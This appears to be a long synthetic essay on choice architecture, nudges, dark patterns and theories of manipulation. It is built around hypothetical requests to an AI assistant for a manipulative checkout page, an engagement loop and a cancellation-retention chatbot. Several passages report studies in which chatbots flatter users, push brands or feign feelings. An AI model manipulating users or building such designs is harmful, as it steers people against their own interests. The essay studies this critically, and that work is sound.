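# Where AI Assistants Should Draw the Line When Asked to Design Manipulative Choice Architectures

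## Choice architecture, nudges, dark patterns and the requests assistants receive

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing among them. Examples include the order of dishes in a canteen, a pre-ticked box on a checkout page, and the number of screens a subscriber must go through to cancel. Companies now ask AI assistants, the general-purpose chat systems built on large language models, to design and code choice architectures. Much of this work is harmless, but some of it steers people in ways that many would call manipulation.

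That raises two questions. The first is what separates a legitimate push from manipulation. The second is what an assistant should do when its client, the person or company that gives it the work, asks for something manipulative or close to it.

### Why some arrangement is unavoidable

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the term "choice architecture" familiar. Their book *Nudge* (2008) begins with an invented official, Carolyn, who runs the cafeterias of a large city's schools. She can raise or lower the consumption of many items by as much as 25 percent by moving the food around, without changing the menu. She could try to reproduce what the children would pick "on their own", but what they pick depends on where the food is. If she set the order at random, the children at some schools would eat worse than those at others. She has to arrange the food somehow,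 so she can't avoid influencing what the children eat.

Forms work the same way through their defaults, the options that take effect if a person does nothing. Thaler and Sunstein's example is their own university, where employees can revise their benefits every November. If an employee forgets, the university can carry last year's choice forward or set it back to zero. Carrying it forward suits health insurance, which few people want to lose by accident. Setting it back to zero suits an account for medical and childcare costs, because employees' needs change and they lose whatever they do not spend within the year. A form can also require a choice, but people often find that "a nuisance or worse", as Thaler and Sunstein put it in a passage that Harvard Law School's *Intelligent Design* quotes.

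The best-known measurement of a default's effect comes from retirement savings. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed its 401(k), a retirement savings plan that many employers offer. Until April 1998, employees had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically and let them opt out. Of the employees hired in the first year of the new rule, 86% participated, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who still had to sign up themselves.

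People usually cite those figures, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) does, but they understate the effect. The earlier group had been at the company about a year longer, and participation rises with time in the job. When Madrian and Shea compared the two groups at the same length of service, participation was 37% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period on the day it began enrolling employees automatically, which might have explained part of the rise. To check this, Madrian and Shea compared two groups hired before the change, neither of them automatically enrolled. Participation was 48.7% in the group that had to wait the full year and 49.4% in the group that didn't, so the waiting period explains almost none of the rise.

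The default also affected how much people saved. The company had set it at 3% of pay, in a money market fund, and 76% of the participants hired under the new rule kept both settings. Among participants hired earlier, only about one in ten had chosen 3%, while more than a third had chosen 6%. Some of the new 3% savers would otherwise have saved nothing. But Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees would have joined anyway at some other rate, and ended up at 3% because it was the default. They attribute this to inertia and to a tendency to take the default as the company's advice. That tendency matters well beyond pensions, because people who read a ticked box as a recommendation are trusting whoever ticked it.

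### Nudges

Automatic enrolment is the standard example of a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding an option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. They add that the intervention "must be easy and cheap to avoid". Placing fruit at eye level is therefore a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Candy moved to an obscure corner takes more effort to find, even if that effort is only attention. In a footnote, Thaler and Sunstein accept this only while the extra effort is small, so a design that hides an option too well is not a nudge.

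The definition of a nudge does not mention purpose, so Carolyn would still be nudging if she took bribes from suppliers and put their desserts first. Thaler and Sunstein rule out such conduct with a separate principle, libertarian paternalism, under which choice architects may steer people towards what makes them better off "as judged by themselves", but must leave them free to choose otherwise. They consider freedom to choose the best safeguard against bad design. Sunstein (2025), in *Nudges and Nudging*, still defines nudges as "liberty-preserving".

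The pension figures make that safeguard look weaker than Thaler and Sunstein suggest. Every employee could change the contribution rate at any time, but three quarters of the participants stayed at a rate that few of their predecessors had picked. The right to opt out helps only the people who notice it and get round to using it.

Some defenders of nudging argue that since every layout pushes people somewhere, pushing them on purpose cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) replies with an example. Jones is on a crowded subway car and cannot help bumping into other passengers, but Jones bumps a rival for a job, just before the interview, out of the door as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse this bump. The reply seems right, because people who have to choose a layout can still be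 criticized for their reasons for choosing it.

### Dark patterns

Web designers came to the same problem by collecting bad examples. In July 2010 Harry Brignull (2010), a user-experience designer, proposed the name "dark patterns" for interfaces carefully designed, with a sound grasp of psychology, to trick people into doing what they otherwise would not. The name distinguished them from antipatterns, which are bad designs caused by laziness or error. A month later he opened a website that List Apart's *Dark Patterns* describes as "naming and shaming" the companies responsible. The site has since moved to a new address and adopted "Deceptive Patterns" as its name and preferred term, on the advice of the World Wide Web Foundation's Tech Policy Design Lab. The older term is still used in research and in law, including the European Union's Digital Services Act. In current use, a dark pattern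 is an interface design that deceives, pressures or obstructs people to steer them towards what benefits the business.

Brignull's first list mixed tactics with the settings where they appear. For *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018), Gray, Kou and colleagues gathered 118 examples, mostly from social media, designers' blogs and the news, and re-sorted them into five families by the strategy behind each design. The screens below come from their collection, so some of the companies may well have changed them since.

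| Family | What the design does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nagging | Interrupts people, often repeatedly, with something other than what they came to do | Instagram asks users to turn on notifications and offers only "Not Now" and "OK" |
| Obstruction | Makes a process harder than it needs to be, to put people off | Stamps.com requires a phone call in business hours to close an account, and leaves that instruction in its list of frequently asked questions |
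| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays relevant information | SportsDirect adds an unrequested item to the basket, and the shopper has to leave the checkout to remove it |
| Interface interference | Favours some actions over others through layout, wording or preset choices | Delish.com words the refusal of its newsletter as "No thanks, I'll have a microwave dinner tonight" |
| Forced action | Demands an extra step before people can go on | Windows 10 will not shut down or restart without installing a waiting update |

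The microwave-dinner button is an example of confirmshaming, which means wording a refusal so that people feel ashamed to decline. Another example from the same family of designs is a countdown timer on the checkout page of a sunglasses-camera shop. The timer supposedly guaranteed delivery within a few weeks, but it restarted when it reached zero.

The boundaries between the families have moved a little. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) merged ten lists of dark patterns by academics, practitioners and regulators. It placed nagging under forced action and added a new family, social engineering, for countdown timers, confirmshaming and similar pressure. It kept preselected options under interface interference but renamed them "bad defaults".

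A deeper disagreement concerns intent. Brignull defines a dark pattern as something a designer crafted to trick people. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) keeps this requirement and treats intention as a key difference between a deceptive pattern and a merely incompetent one. The 2024 ontology, however, counts designs that impair a person's ability to choose freely "regardless of the designer's intent". An assistant has a practical reason to prefer the ontology's definition, because it can read a screen's specification but often has to guess the motive behind it.

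Under either version, matching a design to an entry in the catalogue isn't enough to show that the design is wrong. Preselection is listed as a dark pattern, but automatic enrolment also works this way. It is also a respected design pattern, "Good Defaults", which Baroni and colleagues describe as filling in a form with the values that most people would enter anyway. A ticked box is a reason to look closer, but judging it requires some account of what would make it wrong.

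### Manipulation, between persuasion and coercion

Philosophers place manipulation between two clearer kinds of influence: rational persuasion, which gives people reasons and lets them weigh those reasons, and coercion, which uses force or threats. Manipulation is influence that is neither of these and that people usually think is wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the middle ground between persuasion and force with an example. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. He has tried reasoning with her and failed, and he is unwilling to force her. He can still exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty about hers, nag her, play on one of her fears, or lead her to doubt her own judgement. Each could reasonably count as manipulation, though the details matter. For example, if Tonya plans something seriously immoral, making her feel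 guilty may be fair.

Condemning everything in the middle ground as manipulation would leave rational persuasion as the only legitimate form of influence, which few people accept. There is some evidence that patients agree to an operation more readily when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon has to mention one of the two first, and the choice may influence the patient by something other than reasons. The middle ground therefore needs dividing, but the proposed definitions conflict over whether influence is manipulative because people cannot see it, because it bypasses or corrupts their reasoning, or because it serves somebody else's interests.

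A definition of manipulation would not settle whether a manipulative nudge is wrong, because some philosophers hold that a nudge can be manipulative and still justified. The terms "dark pattern" and "manipulation" also do not mean quite the same thing. Some dark patterns are close to deception, such as slipping an item into a shopper's basket, while others are closer to coercion, such as a computer that will not shut down until it has updated.

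### The person who is not in the conversation

An AI system can manipulate the person it is talking to. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts designed to elicit dark patterns such as feigned friendship, flattery and favouritism towards the developer's own products. It found dark patterns in 48% of the conversations on average. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

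An assistant that builds a checkout page raises a different problem, because the end users whom the page will affect are normally absent from the conversation. The assistant may be entirely honest with its client, who knows what a resetting timer does and wants one for that reason. But the end users cannot object, and the assistant cannot ask them what they would want. It knows only what the client chooses to mention about them. A model could do well on DarkBench and still build the page, because most of the benchmark's six categories concern how a chatbot treats its own user. One category, harmful generation, includes material that a user could turn on other people, such as a story for spreading misinformation, but none of the six covers interface design.

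A hypothetical company illustrates the problem. It sells a meditation app by subscription and uses a general-purpose assistant for design and programming. Nothing about the app is sinister. The company sends the assistant three requests.

Request A concerns paying and leaving:

> Build our checkout page and our cancellation flow. Preselect the annual plan. Put a countdown timer on the introductory price and restart it whenever it reaches zero. Label the button for declining the offer "No thanks, I don't need peace of mind". Make customers go through six screens to cancel.

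Each item has a counterpart in the catalogues: a preselected option, a resetting timer, confirmshaming, and obstruction.

Request B concerns the app itself:

> Design a loop that brings people back every day. Count their daily sessions as a streak that resets to zero when they miss a day. Notify them when a streak is about to end. Give out rewards at random times, so nobody knows when the next one is coming.

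Designers call this an engagement loop, a cycle of prompt, action and reward meant to bring people back to a product. The random timing makes it a variable reward schedule, which sustains a behaviour longer than a reward that comes every time. This request fits the dark pattern catalogues less well. Persistent notifications may amount to nagging. Gray and colleagues list some kinds of gamification under forced action, but their examples are games that make people repeat tedious tasks or pay to avoid them.

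Request C has no screen to speak of:

> Write a chat agent that opens when a subscriber tries to cancel and talks them out of it.

The closest example to the agent in the 2018 collection is the telephone line. Gray and colleagues observe that companies that make customers call to cancel typically use the call to press them to stay. The agent would do the same in writing, at any hour, with every subscriber who tried to leave. Because it would talk to end users directly, it could be tested with a benchmark like DarkBench once it was running. Whether the assistant should write it is a separate question, which arises before the agent has talked to any subscriber.

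## The view that manipulation is influence people cannot see

On one account, manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion because it is hidden from its target. The political theorist Alan Ware gave an early version in 1981. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, the target does not know, or does not understand, how somebody is influencing her. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an especially influential recent version, written with targeted advertising and election campaigns in mind. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides.

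On this view, an influence is covert if people are not conscious of it and could not easily become so by trying to work out what is affecting them. A clear notice that a hurried shopper skips is therefore not covert. The weaknesses include biases that most people share, such as the pull of a first number on later estimates, and personal ones, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. A clumsy layout that misleads people by accident is not manipulation, because manipulation has to be intentional.

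### Why concealment would matter

People usually offer reasons and make threats openly. Someone who gives in to a threat knows why she gave in, and resents the threat. Someone who discovers she was manipulated feels "played", as Susser and colleagues put it, because she realizes she did not understand her own motives at the time.

Advertisers, friends and shop layouts influence people all day, yet people do not constantly feel manipulated. Susser and colleagues explain that when people notice an influence, they can weigh it, allow for it, and include it when they explain to themselves why they chose as they did. Concealment prevents this. Susser and colleagues conclude that manipulation harms autonomy, a person's ability to be the author of her own decisions, and that this harm goes deeper than any money she loses.

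Lying is one way to manipulate someone. In their example, someone who wants a partner to clean the house invents a visit from the partner's mother. But a manipulator can also exploit guilt, desire or the biases psychologists have catalogued, without changing the target's beliefs. Digital products make this easier, because they collect evidence of people's weaknesses and can change what they display in response. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements at them.

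Susser and colleagues do not consider nutrition labels manipulative, because labels encourage people to slow down and think. They call placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria "plausibly manipulative" because it is meant to work outside people's awareness and relies on a bias. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if its benefit outweighs its harm. Carolyn, the cafeteria manager, would then owe the children a justification even for arranging the food to steer them toward fruit rather than dessert.

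Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to show it by experiment. Manipulation might even help someone do what she already wanted to do, such as save money or stop smoking. This argument doesn't refute the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, but it weakens the claim that hidden influence is wrong because it reduces autonomy.

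### Existence, mechanism and purpose

An influence can be hidden in three respects, and a design may be open in one of them and closed in another.

People may not know the influence exists. Suppose the meditation company guessed from a visitor's browsing that she was sleeping badly, and reordered the plans on its website to put the most expensive one beside a picture of a sleeping woman. She would see an ordinary page and have no reason to think anyone had arranged it for her.

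People may know that something is influencing them without knowing how it works. Everyone who uses the app in request B would see the rewards, and most would guess that the company wants them back tomorrow, but far fewer would know why the rewards come at random times.

People may instead misjudge whose purpose the influence serves. If Carolyn took bribes from suppliers, the children could see the desserts in front and might understand that prominent food sells, but they would assume that she had the school's interests in mind. Some philosophers think manipulation consists in misleading people about one's intentions. Radim Belohrad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". The retention agent in request C could manipulate in this way by presenting itself as a helpful advisor while under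 instructions to keep the customer subscribed.

Demanding full openness in all three respects would be too much. Sunstein has objected that if hiddenness defines manipulation, a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets might also have to explain the psychology that makes them effective. Defenders of the view can answer that smokers don't need this explanation, because they already understand that health officials want to put them off smoking and that the pictures are meant to disgust them. An influence would then be hidden when people's reasonable assumptions about it are false. The resetting timer in request A is hidden in this sense. Shoppers see the clock and know that clocks hurry people, but they assume something will happen when it reaches zero.

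### Publicity, transparency and resistibility

Thaler and Sunstein have their own safeguard against hidden influence, adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls held that principles of justice must be ones that a society could acknowledge openly. *Nudge* applies this idea to policy, arguing that a government should not choose a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. Thaler and Sunstein recommend the same rule to private companies. They give a practical reason, that exposure would be embarrassing, and a moral one, that a government which hides its methods treats citizens as tools. They use the rule to exclude subliminal messages, even in a good cause.

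This is the publicity test, and an assistant can apply it without knowing the client's motives. It can draft an honest caption for each element of the design and consider whether the client would publish it. An employer could explain on the pension form, "We enrol you automatically because most employees want to save." The meditation company would be unlikely to print "This timer restarts when it reaches zero" under its timer, because customers would then know that the deadline is false.

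In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), the philosopher Luc Bovens pointed out a gap in the publicity test. A government might announce and defend a general policy of using subliminal images against some social evil, but television viewers still couldn't tell when it was happening. Bovens therefore wanted a watchful person to be able to identify each particular use. A sentence about "personalized offers" in the terms of service would satisfy a loose reading of the publicity test but fail this stricter requirement.

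Pelle Guldborg Hansen and Andreas Maaløe Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, also found publicity insufficient. They call a nudge transparent if the people it affects could reasonably be expected to recognize the intention behind it and the means it uses from encountering it. They classify nudges by whether they are transparent and by whether they act on automatic behaviour or engage deliberate thought. The table gives an example of each combination.

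| | Transparent | Non-transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on automatic behaviour | Calm music while passengers board a plane | Smaller plates in a canteen, so that people eat less |
| Engages deliberate thought | "Look right" painted on the road at a London crossing | A risk worded so that patients will lean towards one treatment |

For Hansen and Jespersen, only nudges in the non-transparent column are open to the charge of manipulation in the objectionable sense, and only those in its lower cell manipulate choice. Smaller plates, in the upper cell, change what people do without their making a choice about it. The scheme helps sort requests, but it depends on what people can "reasonably be expected" to recognize, which a designer who knows the trade will tend to overestimate.

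The bioethicist Yashar Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the Concept of Nudge*, argued that a nudge must be easy to resist, which requires more than visibility. The person must be able to become aware of the pressure and to hold back the response it triggers, and nothing in the situation may seriously interfere with either ability. If an influence leaves every option available but fails this condition, Saghai calls it a prod. Someone who subscribes at two in the morning after a bad night might be able to notice a countdown timer and still be in no state to resist it. Saghai's condition also makes part of the dispute empirical, because experiments can measure whether people who notice a nudge resist it.

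### Influence in plain sight

The most common objection to the hidden-influence view is that much manipulation is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions peer pressure, nagging and guilt trips. A teenager who nags for a new phone, for example, hides neither the method nor the aim. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) add in *Online manipulation* that people complain about obviously manipulative advertisements. If manipulation were hidden by definition, these people would be misusing the word.

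The confirmshaming button in Request A is a good test case. The customer has to read the wording to decline, so she can see that somebody wants her to feel foolish and can easily guess who and why.

Susser and colleagues reply that overt guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt to guilt-trip someone covertly. They would call a person who often does this manipulative, but would say the person has succeeded in manipulating someone only when the target is unaware of the strategy. This reply fits a heavy-handed hint at dinner but not the button, because a designer who puts a sentence in large type at the centre of the screen has not tried to hide it.

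Jongepier and Klenk describe other ways to defend the view. A defender could reclassify open pressure as mild coercion, but declining the offer takes one click and causes a moment's irritation, which is a very low bar for coercion. A defender could also distinguish between kinds of awareness, since a person may know in general that a social network manipulates her but not keep it in mind while she is scrolling. That is plausible for streaks and feeds. It also changes the view a good deal, because knowledge would then protect people only if they could use it at the right moment, which is close to Saghai's condition.

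Gregory Whitfield's version, also described in the Encyclopedia, requires only that the manipulator's intentions be deniable. A company could perhaps say that its confirmshaming button was a joke. But when confirmshaming works, it is hard to believe that it does so because customers are unsure what the company wants.

A defender of this view can consistently say that confirmshaming is unkind or unfair but not manipulative. That position would be awkward for an assistant that screened designs only for hidden influence, because it would refuse the timer but build the shaming button and the six cancellation screens, which customers can see. Other accounts treat pressure as a form of manipulation in its own right.

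### What happens when people know about a default

If nudges depended on concealment, telling people about them would make them useless. Bovens suspected something like this and wrote that nudges "typically work best in the dark". A 2011 House of Lords report called it preferable for governments to tell people directly about defaults, but accepted that it was enough if a perceptive person could work out what was going on, partly because fuller openness might weaken the effect.

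Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested the suspicion in *Warning* with advance directives, the forms on which people state what treatment they want if they become too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, aged about 50 on average. (The article gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another.) They filled in a hypothetical form on which the researchers had already ticked either the options for comfort or the options for prolonging life. The researchers told some participants before they began, and the rest afterwards, that there were two groups with opposite boxes ticked. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked.

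The figures below give the share of answers that favoured comfort, averaged over five treatments such as dialysis and feeding tubes.

| When participants learned about the default | Comfort ticked | Prolonging life ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after choosing | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| After choosing, then on a blank second form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

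This study shows that disclosure weakens the effect of defaults but does not remove it, which is close to how Loewenstein and colleagues put it and fairer than the usual summary that defaults survive disclosure. The gap among those warned in advance was more than two fifths smaller, and among the individual treatments it was statistically significant only for dialysis. More strikingly, the earlier ticks still affected the answers people gave on the blank form. These people knew that the researchers had picked the ticked boxes at random, so the ticks were not anyone's advice, and changing an answer took no more effort than repeating it.

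Participants also chose an overall goal of care on the form. The default had no detectable effect on this choice, and more than three quarters of every group chose comfort, warned or not. These well-educated participants apparently had firm views about the general aim and much weaker ones about ventilators. A default seems to have the most influence where people have not made up their minds.

The warning in that study disclosed that a default existed, but the people who set it had no stake in the answers. *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) also disclosed what the default was for. In one experiment, 817 online workers imagined renting an apartment with optional energy-saving features. The landlord said he wanted tenants to take them, either to help the environment or to get himself a tax break. He also explained, before or after the tenants chose, that making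 the features standard would lead more people to keep them. Tenants took 11.2 features on average when the features were standard and 5.5 when they had to be added. Those who heard the explanation first had been told that there was a default, how it worked and what it was for, but this made no measurable difference to the gap, even when the landlord's motive was the tax break.

The same held for real choices. Steffel and colleagues offered free hot chocolate to 210 people on a university campus, with a sign saying whether it came with whipped cream. When another sign disclosed the default and its intent, 90% took the cream if it was standard and 2% if it was not. Without that sign, the figures were 100% and 6%. Disclosure also left the effect of the default intact among 429 online workers choosing how many paid surveys to do and 363 students deciding what an imaginary social network could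 share about them. When the team pooled all their experiments except the hot chocolate one, the default effect was 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without, not a reliable difference.

In another apartment experiment, with 779 participants, some of the upgrades were luxuries that mainly profited the landlord. Participants who learned how he hoped to influence them chose fewer luxuries, 4.9 on average compared with 6.1. So the knowledge did enter their deliberation, as Susser and colleagues' theory predicts, and they held the attempt against him. But they chose fewer whether the luxuries were standard or optional, and the default still influenced their choices. Steffel and colleagues attribute this to attention. In their account, people first think of reasons to keep what they already have, and knowing about this habit does not show them how to correct for it.

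*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), a laboratory study led by Hendrik Bruns, compared different kinds of information about a default. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands could give money towards reducing carbon emissions, and a default amount raised what they gave. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, others its purpose, and others both. None of these messages significantly changed the default's effect. A later meta-analysis includes the study as three comparisons, with 333, 210 and 212 participants.

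That meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), is the broadest test so far, combining 117 effects from 23 publications. On average, nudges with a transparency message changed behaviour more than the same nudges without one. This appears to be the opposite of what Bovens predicted, but the advantage disappeared when Bruns and colleagues limited the analysis to studies that also had a group with no nudge, although few studies were left. The evidence is also narrow, since defaults account for 88% of the effects, only two of the publications report field experiments, and a few research teams did most of the work. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) challenges, on methodological grounds, the prevailing conclusion that transparency does not change a nudge's results.

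Anyone who looks at the form can see a ticked box, so the influence on the "covert" groups in these experiments was not very covert. The experiments compare seeing a default with reading an explanation of it. They provide little evidence about influences that people could not have detected for themselves, such as a page that rearranges itself for an anxious visitor or a reward schedule tuned to bring people back. Disclosure might make much more difference in those cases.

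### Recognizing the steering and following it anyway

Dark patterns give a harder test than pension forms, because people who recognize one have good reason to resist it. Kerstin Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues (2021) surveyed 406 people online about manipulative interfaces. Most knew that such designs could influence them, and many, especially younger respondents, could recognize the designs. This awareness did not equip them to resist, perhaps partly because they were unsure what harm the designs could do them. One participant supplied the paper's title, *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*. The survey records how influenced people feel, though, and they may overestimate or underestimate the influence.

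Chatbots add a further difficulty, because a remark that steers the user can look much like one that helps. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers in eleven scenarios, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants easily noticed invented authority, commercial bias and intrusive questions, but often took flattery and long-windedness for ordinary chatbot behaviour. Most of those who noticed a manipulative answer said they would resist it. A smaller group accepted or preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants were reacting to written scenarios, so the results are better evidence of what people approve of than of what they would do. Still, they suggest that someone may recognise flattery and want it anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the hidden-influence view.

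In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them at scripted points, for instance by flattering them or pushing particular brands. Participants could flag any turn that seemed manipulative, but four fifths never flagged any of the manipulative turns. The group without any help followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations.

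Four other groups had a monitoring program, which appeared as an animated dog. Only one version significantly reduced compliance, to 53.7%. It alerted users as soon as it detected steering and required nothing more of them. With a version that also required a written response, compliance was 63.0%, not reliably different from either figure. Briefing people about manipulative tactics beforehand did not significantly help. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

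The successful alert did not make people better at flagging manipulation or increase the awareness they reported afterwards. People who were harder to fool with misinformation flagged more turns but were not reliably less likely to follow the steered recommendations. Participants flagged the chatbot's pretence of human feelings or experiences most often, at 14%, but still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with it. Noticing manipulation and resisting it may therefore be separate things. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite two shopping experiments with a similar pattern. In one, fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that the assistant was promoting sponsored products, and explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect. In the other, people who correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted product.

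The alert's success seems at odds with the failure of Steffel's disclosures. Perhaps an alert gives people a reason to discount a particular piece of advice just as they are about to take it. A note about a default gives them nothing as specific to discount, and the box stays ticked while they read.

### Whether disclosure is enough, and whether it is required

The meditation company might offer to keep its preselected annual plan but print a notice beside it: "We have selected this plan because it earns us more, and most people keep whatever is selected." Nothing would then be hidden. If manipulation is only hidden influence, the assistant should no longer object to the design as manipulative.

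The experiments make this hard to accept. Susser and colleagues objected to concealment because people who are aware of an influence can take it into account and so stay in charge of the decision. With defaults, awareness only partly has this effect. Participants in the advance directive study knew that their forms had been filled in at random, yet the defaults still affected what they said they wanted at the end of their lives. A defender can insist that the definition concerns awareness, not effects, so a disclosed default is never manipulative, however strong its influence, but this gives up much of the reason for caring about the definition. Saghai's condition holds up better because it requires that people be able to resist an influence as well as notice it. The results suggest that people resist most easily when their preferences are already firm, and few people arrive at a checkout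 page with firm preferences about billing periods.

The experiments strengthen the case for requiring disclosure. They found that defaults mostly still work when people are told about them, which weakens the best argument against disclosure, that it would spoil useful nudges. Disclosure may even earn some goodwill. Participants in the landlord experiment rated the landlord's conduct as more ethical when he explained the default before they chose (5.0 compared with 4.4 on a seven-point scale), and they were more willing to deal with him again. An employer who wants automatic enrolment has little to lose by explaining it.

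Still, a notice on every shelf in Carolyn's cafeteria would be absurd, and nobody wrongs a customer by putting the cheapest plan first without comment. It is more reasonable to require that a design would still work if it were disclosed than to require disclosure every time. The Encyclopedia quotes Alan Strudler, who counts influence as manipulation if a chain of events changes what a person does "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Ordinary defaults pass this test because they still work when people know about them. The resetting timer fails because a shopper who knew it would start again would have no reason to hurry. So if a client objects that honesty would ruin a design, the assistant has some evidence that the design is manipulative.

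Passing that test does not show that the preselected annual plan is acceptable, since the plan would pass for the same reason that disclosure fails to protect people from it. In their later experiments, Steffel and colleagues found that having people consider both options together and say which they preferred and why reduced the effect of defaults. A form that requires a choice has a similar effect. On the company's checkout page, the assistant could show the monthly and annual plans side by side, select neither, and let the customer pick one before paying.

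## The view that manipulation bypasses or corrupts reasoning

Disclosed defaults still sway people who know about them, so it makes sense to consider what an influence does to people's reasoning as well as whether they can see it. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, wrote that if philosophers had a dominant view of manipulation, it was some version of the claim that a manipulator must bypass or subvert the other person's rational capacities. Gorin uses "rational capacities" to mean the abilities to revise beliefs logically, judge options by one's own values, take in new information, and act on the result.

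Gorin thinks this view is false but first explains its appeal. Many familiar cases fit it, and it can also be defended by contrasting manipulation with rational persuasion. The argument is that manipulation is wrong and rational persuasion is not, so no act can be both. Since rational persuasion engages people's reasoning, manipulation must bypass or corrupt that reasoning, which would also explain why manipulation is wrong. The weak step is the claim that no act can be both, because giving advice is normally harmless but somebody could still use it to manipulate.

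### Manipulating people with good reasons

Taken literally, "bypass" means the person's reasoning plays no part, as when someone controls another person's brain with a device. Web pages do not work like that, and neither do most manipulators. In one of Gorin's cases, a presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes scripture to win over religious conservatives. They infer that he is like them and vote for him. He depends on their reasoning, because the tactic would fail if they could not draw that inference.

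"Subvert" covers more cases. Officials might frighten the public before introducing a bill that extends their own power, and frightened people judge such bills badly. A manipulator can also exploit an existing weakness. Gorin imagines a doctor whose 90-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment that he has already decided not to give her. He truthfully quotes the death rate instead of the survival rate, and she decides the treatment is too risky. He has not impaired her ability to reason, so a defender of the view has to say that he kept her reasoning from working as it should.

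That depends on what reasoning is for. If it exists to serve the aims a person already has, the view covers the doctor's patient, because she wanted every chance of a longer life, but it doesn't cover Gorin's next case. Jacques believes that without God his life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to continue it. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the best arguments for atheism. Jacques kills himself, a conclusion that followed from his beliefs. A defender of the view can reply that reasoning should lead people to what they really have reason to do, and that James exploited Jacques's mistake about this. Claudia Mills had defended a similar view in 1995, describing manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones.

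Gorin answers with cases in which the manipulator gives good reasons. A man plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. To make sure she will believe it, he spends those months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments. But he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If she later read his journal, she could reasonably say he had been manipulating her all along. In another case, a candidate who cares only about global warming adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well, and wins. She then pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Even if the popular policies were also the right ones, she seems to have manipulated people who voted for good reasons.

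These cases are convincing, and they matter for an assistant that sees only part of a plan. Suppose a company wanted two months of sound articles about sleep, to win readers' trust before selling them a worthless supplement. An assistant that wrote only the articles would find nothing wrong with them, and readers would reason well about them. The fault lies in the company's attitude, since it would have published bad advice if that had worked better. Michael Klenk bases his account of manipulation on this kind of carelessness about reasons. The bypass-or-subvert view therefore misses some manipulation, but it may still explain what is wrong with many finished designs, if someone can define more exactly what it means to subvert a person's reasoning.

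### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In *Manipulation in Politics*, Robert Noggle (2021) repeats a more exact definition from his earlier work, that manipulation is "the attempt to get someone to adopt any faulty mental state". A belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Philosophers call this the trickery account. Its standard example is Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

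This account can explain what is wrong with the confirmshaming button, which the hidden-influence view could not easily do. The company is openly trying to make customers feel ashamed of declining a subscription, when declining is nothing to be ashamed of. The account covers attempts, so it applies even if a customer feels no shame.

Philosophers disagree about whose standard of fault should count. In 1996 Noggle used the manipulator's own standard, as Mills had done. Suppose the founder of the meditation company sincerely but wrongly believes that people who skip a day's meditation damage their health, and asks for a page that will alarm them. The alarm is appropriate by the founder's own standard, so the page is mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, by which the page induces a faulty fear whatever the founder thinks. Both standards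 have awkward results, since the first doesn't count people as manipulators if they have talked themselves into believing their own sales pitch, and the second can count someone who is entirely sincere as one. Anne Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage of "manipulation" is inconsistent on this point.

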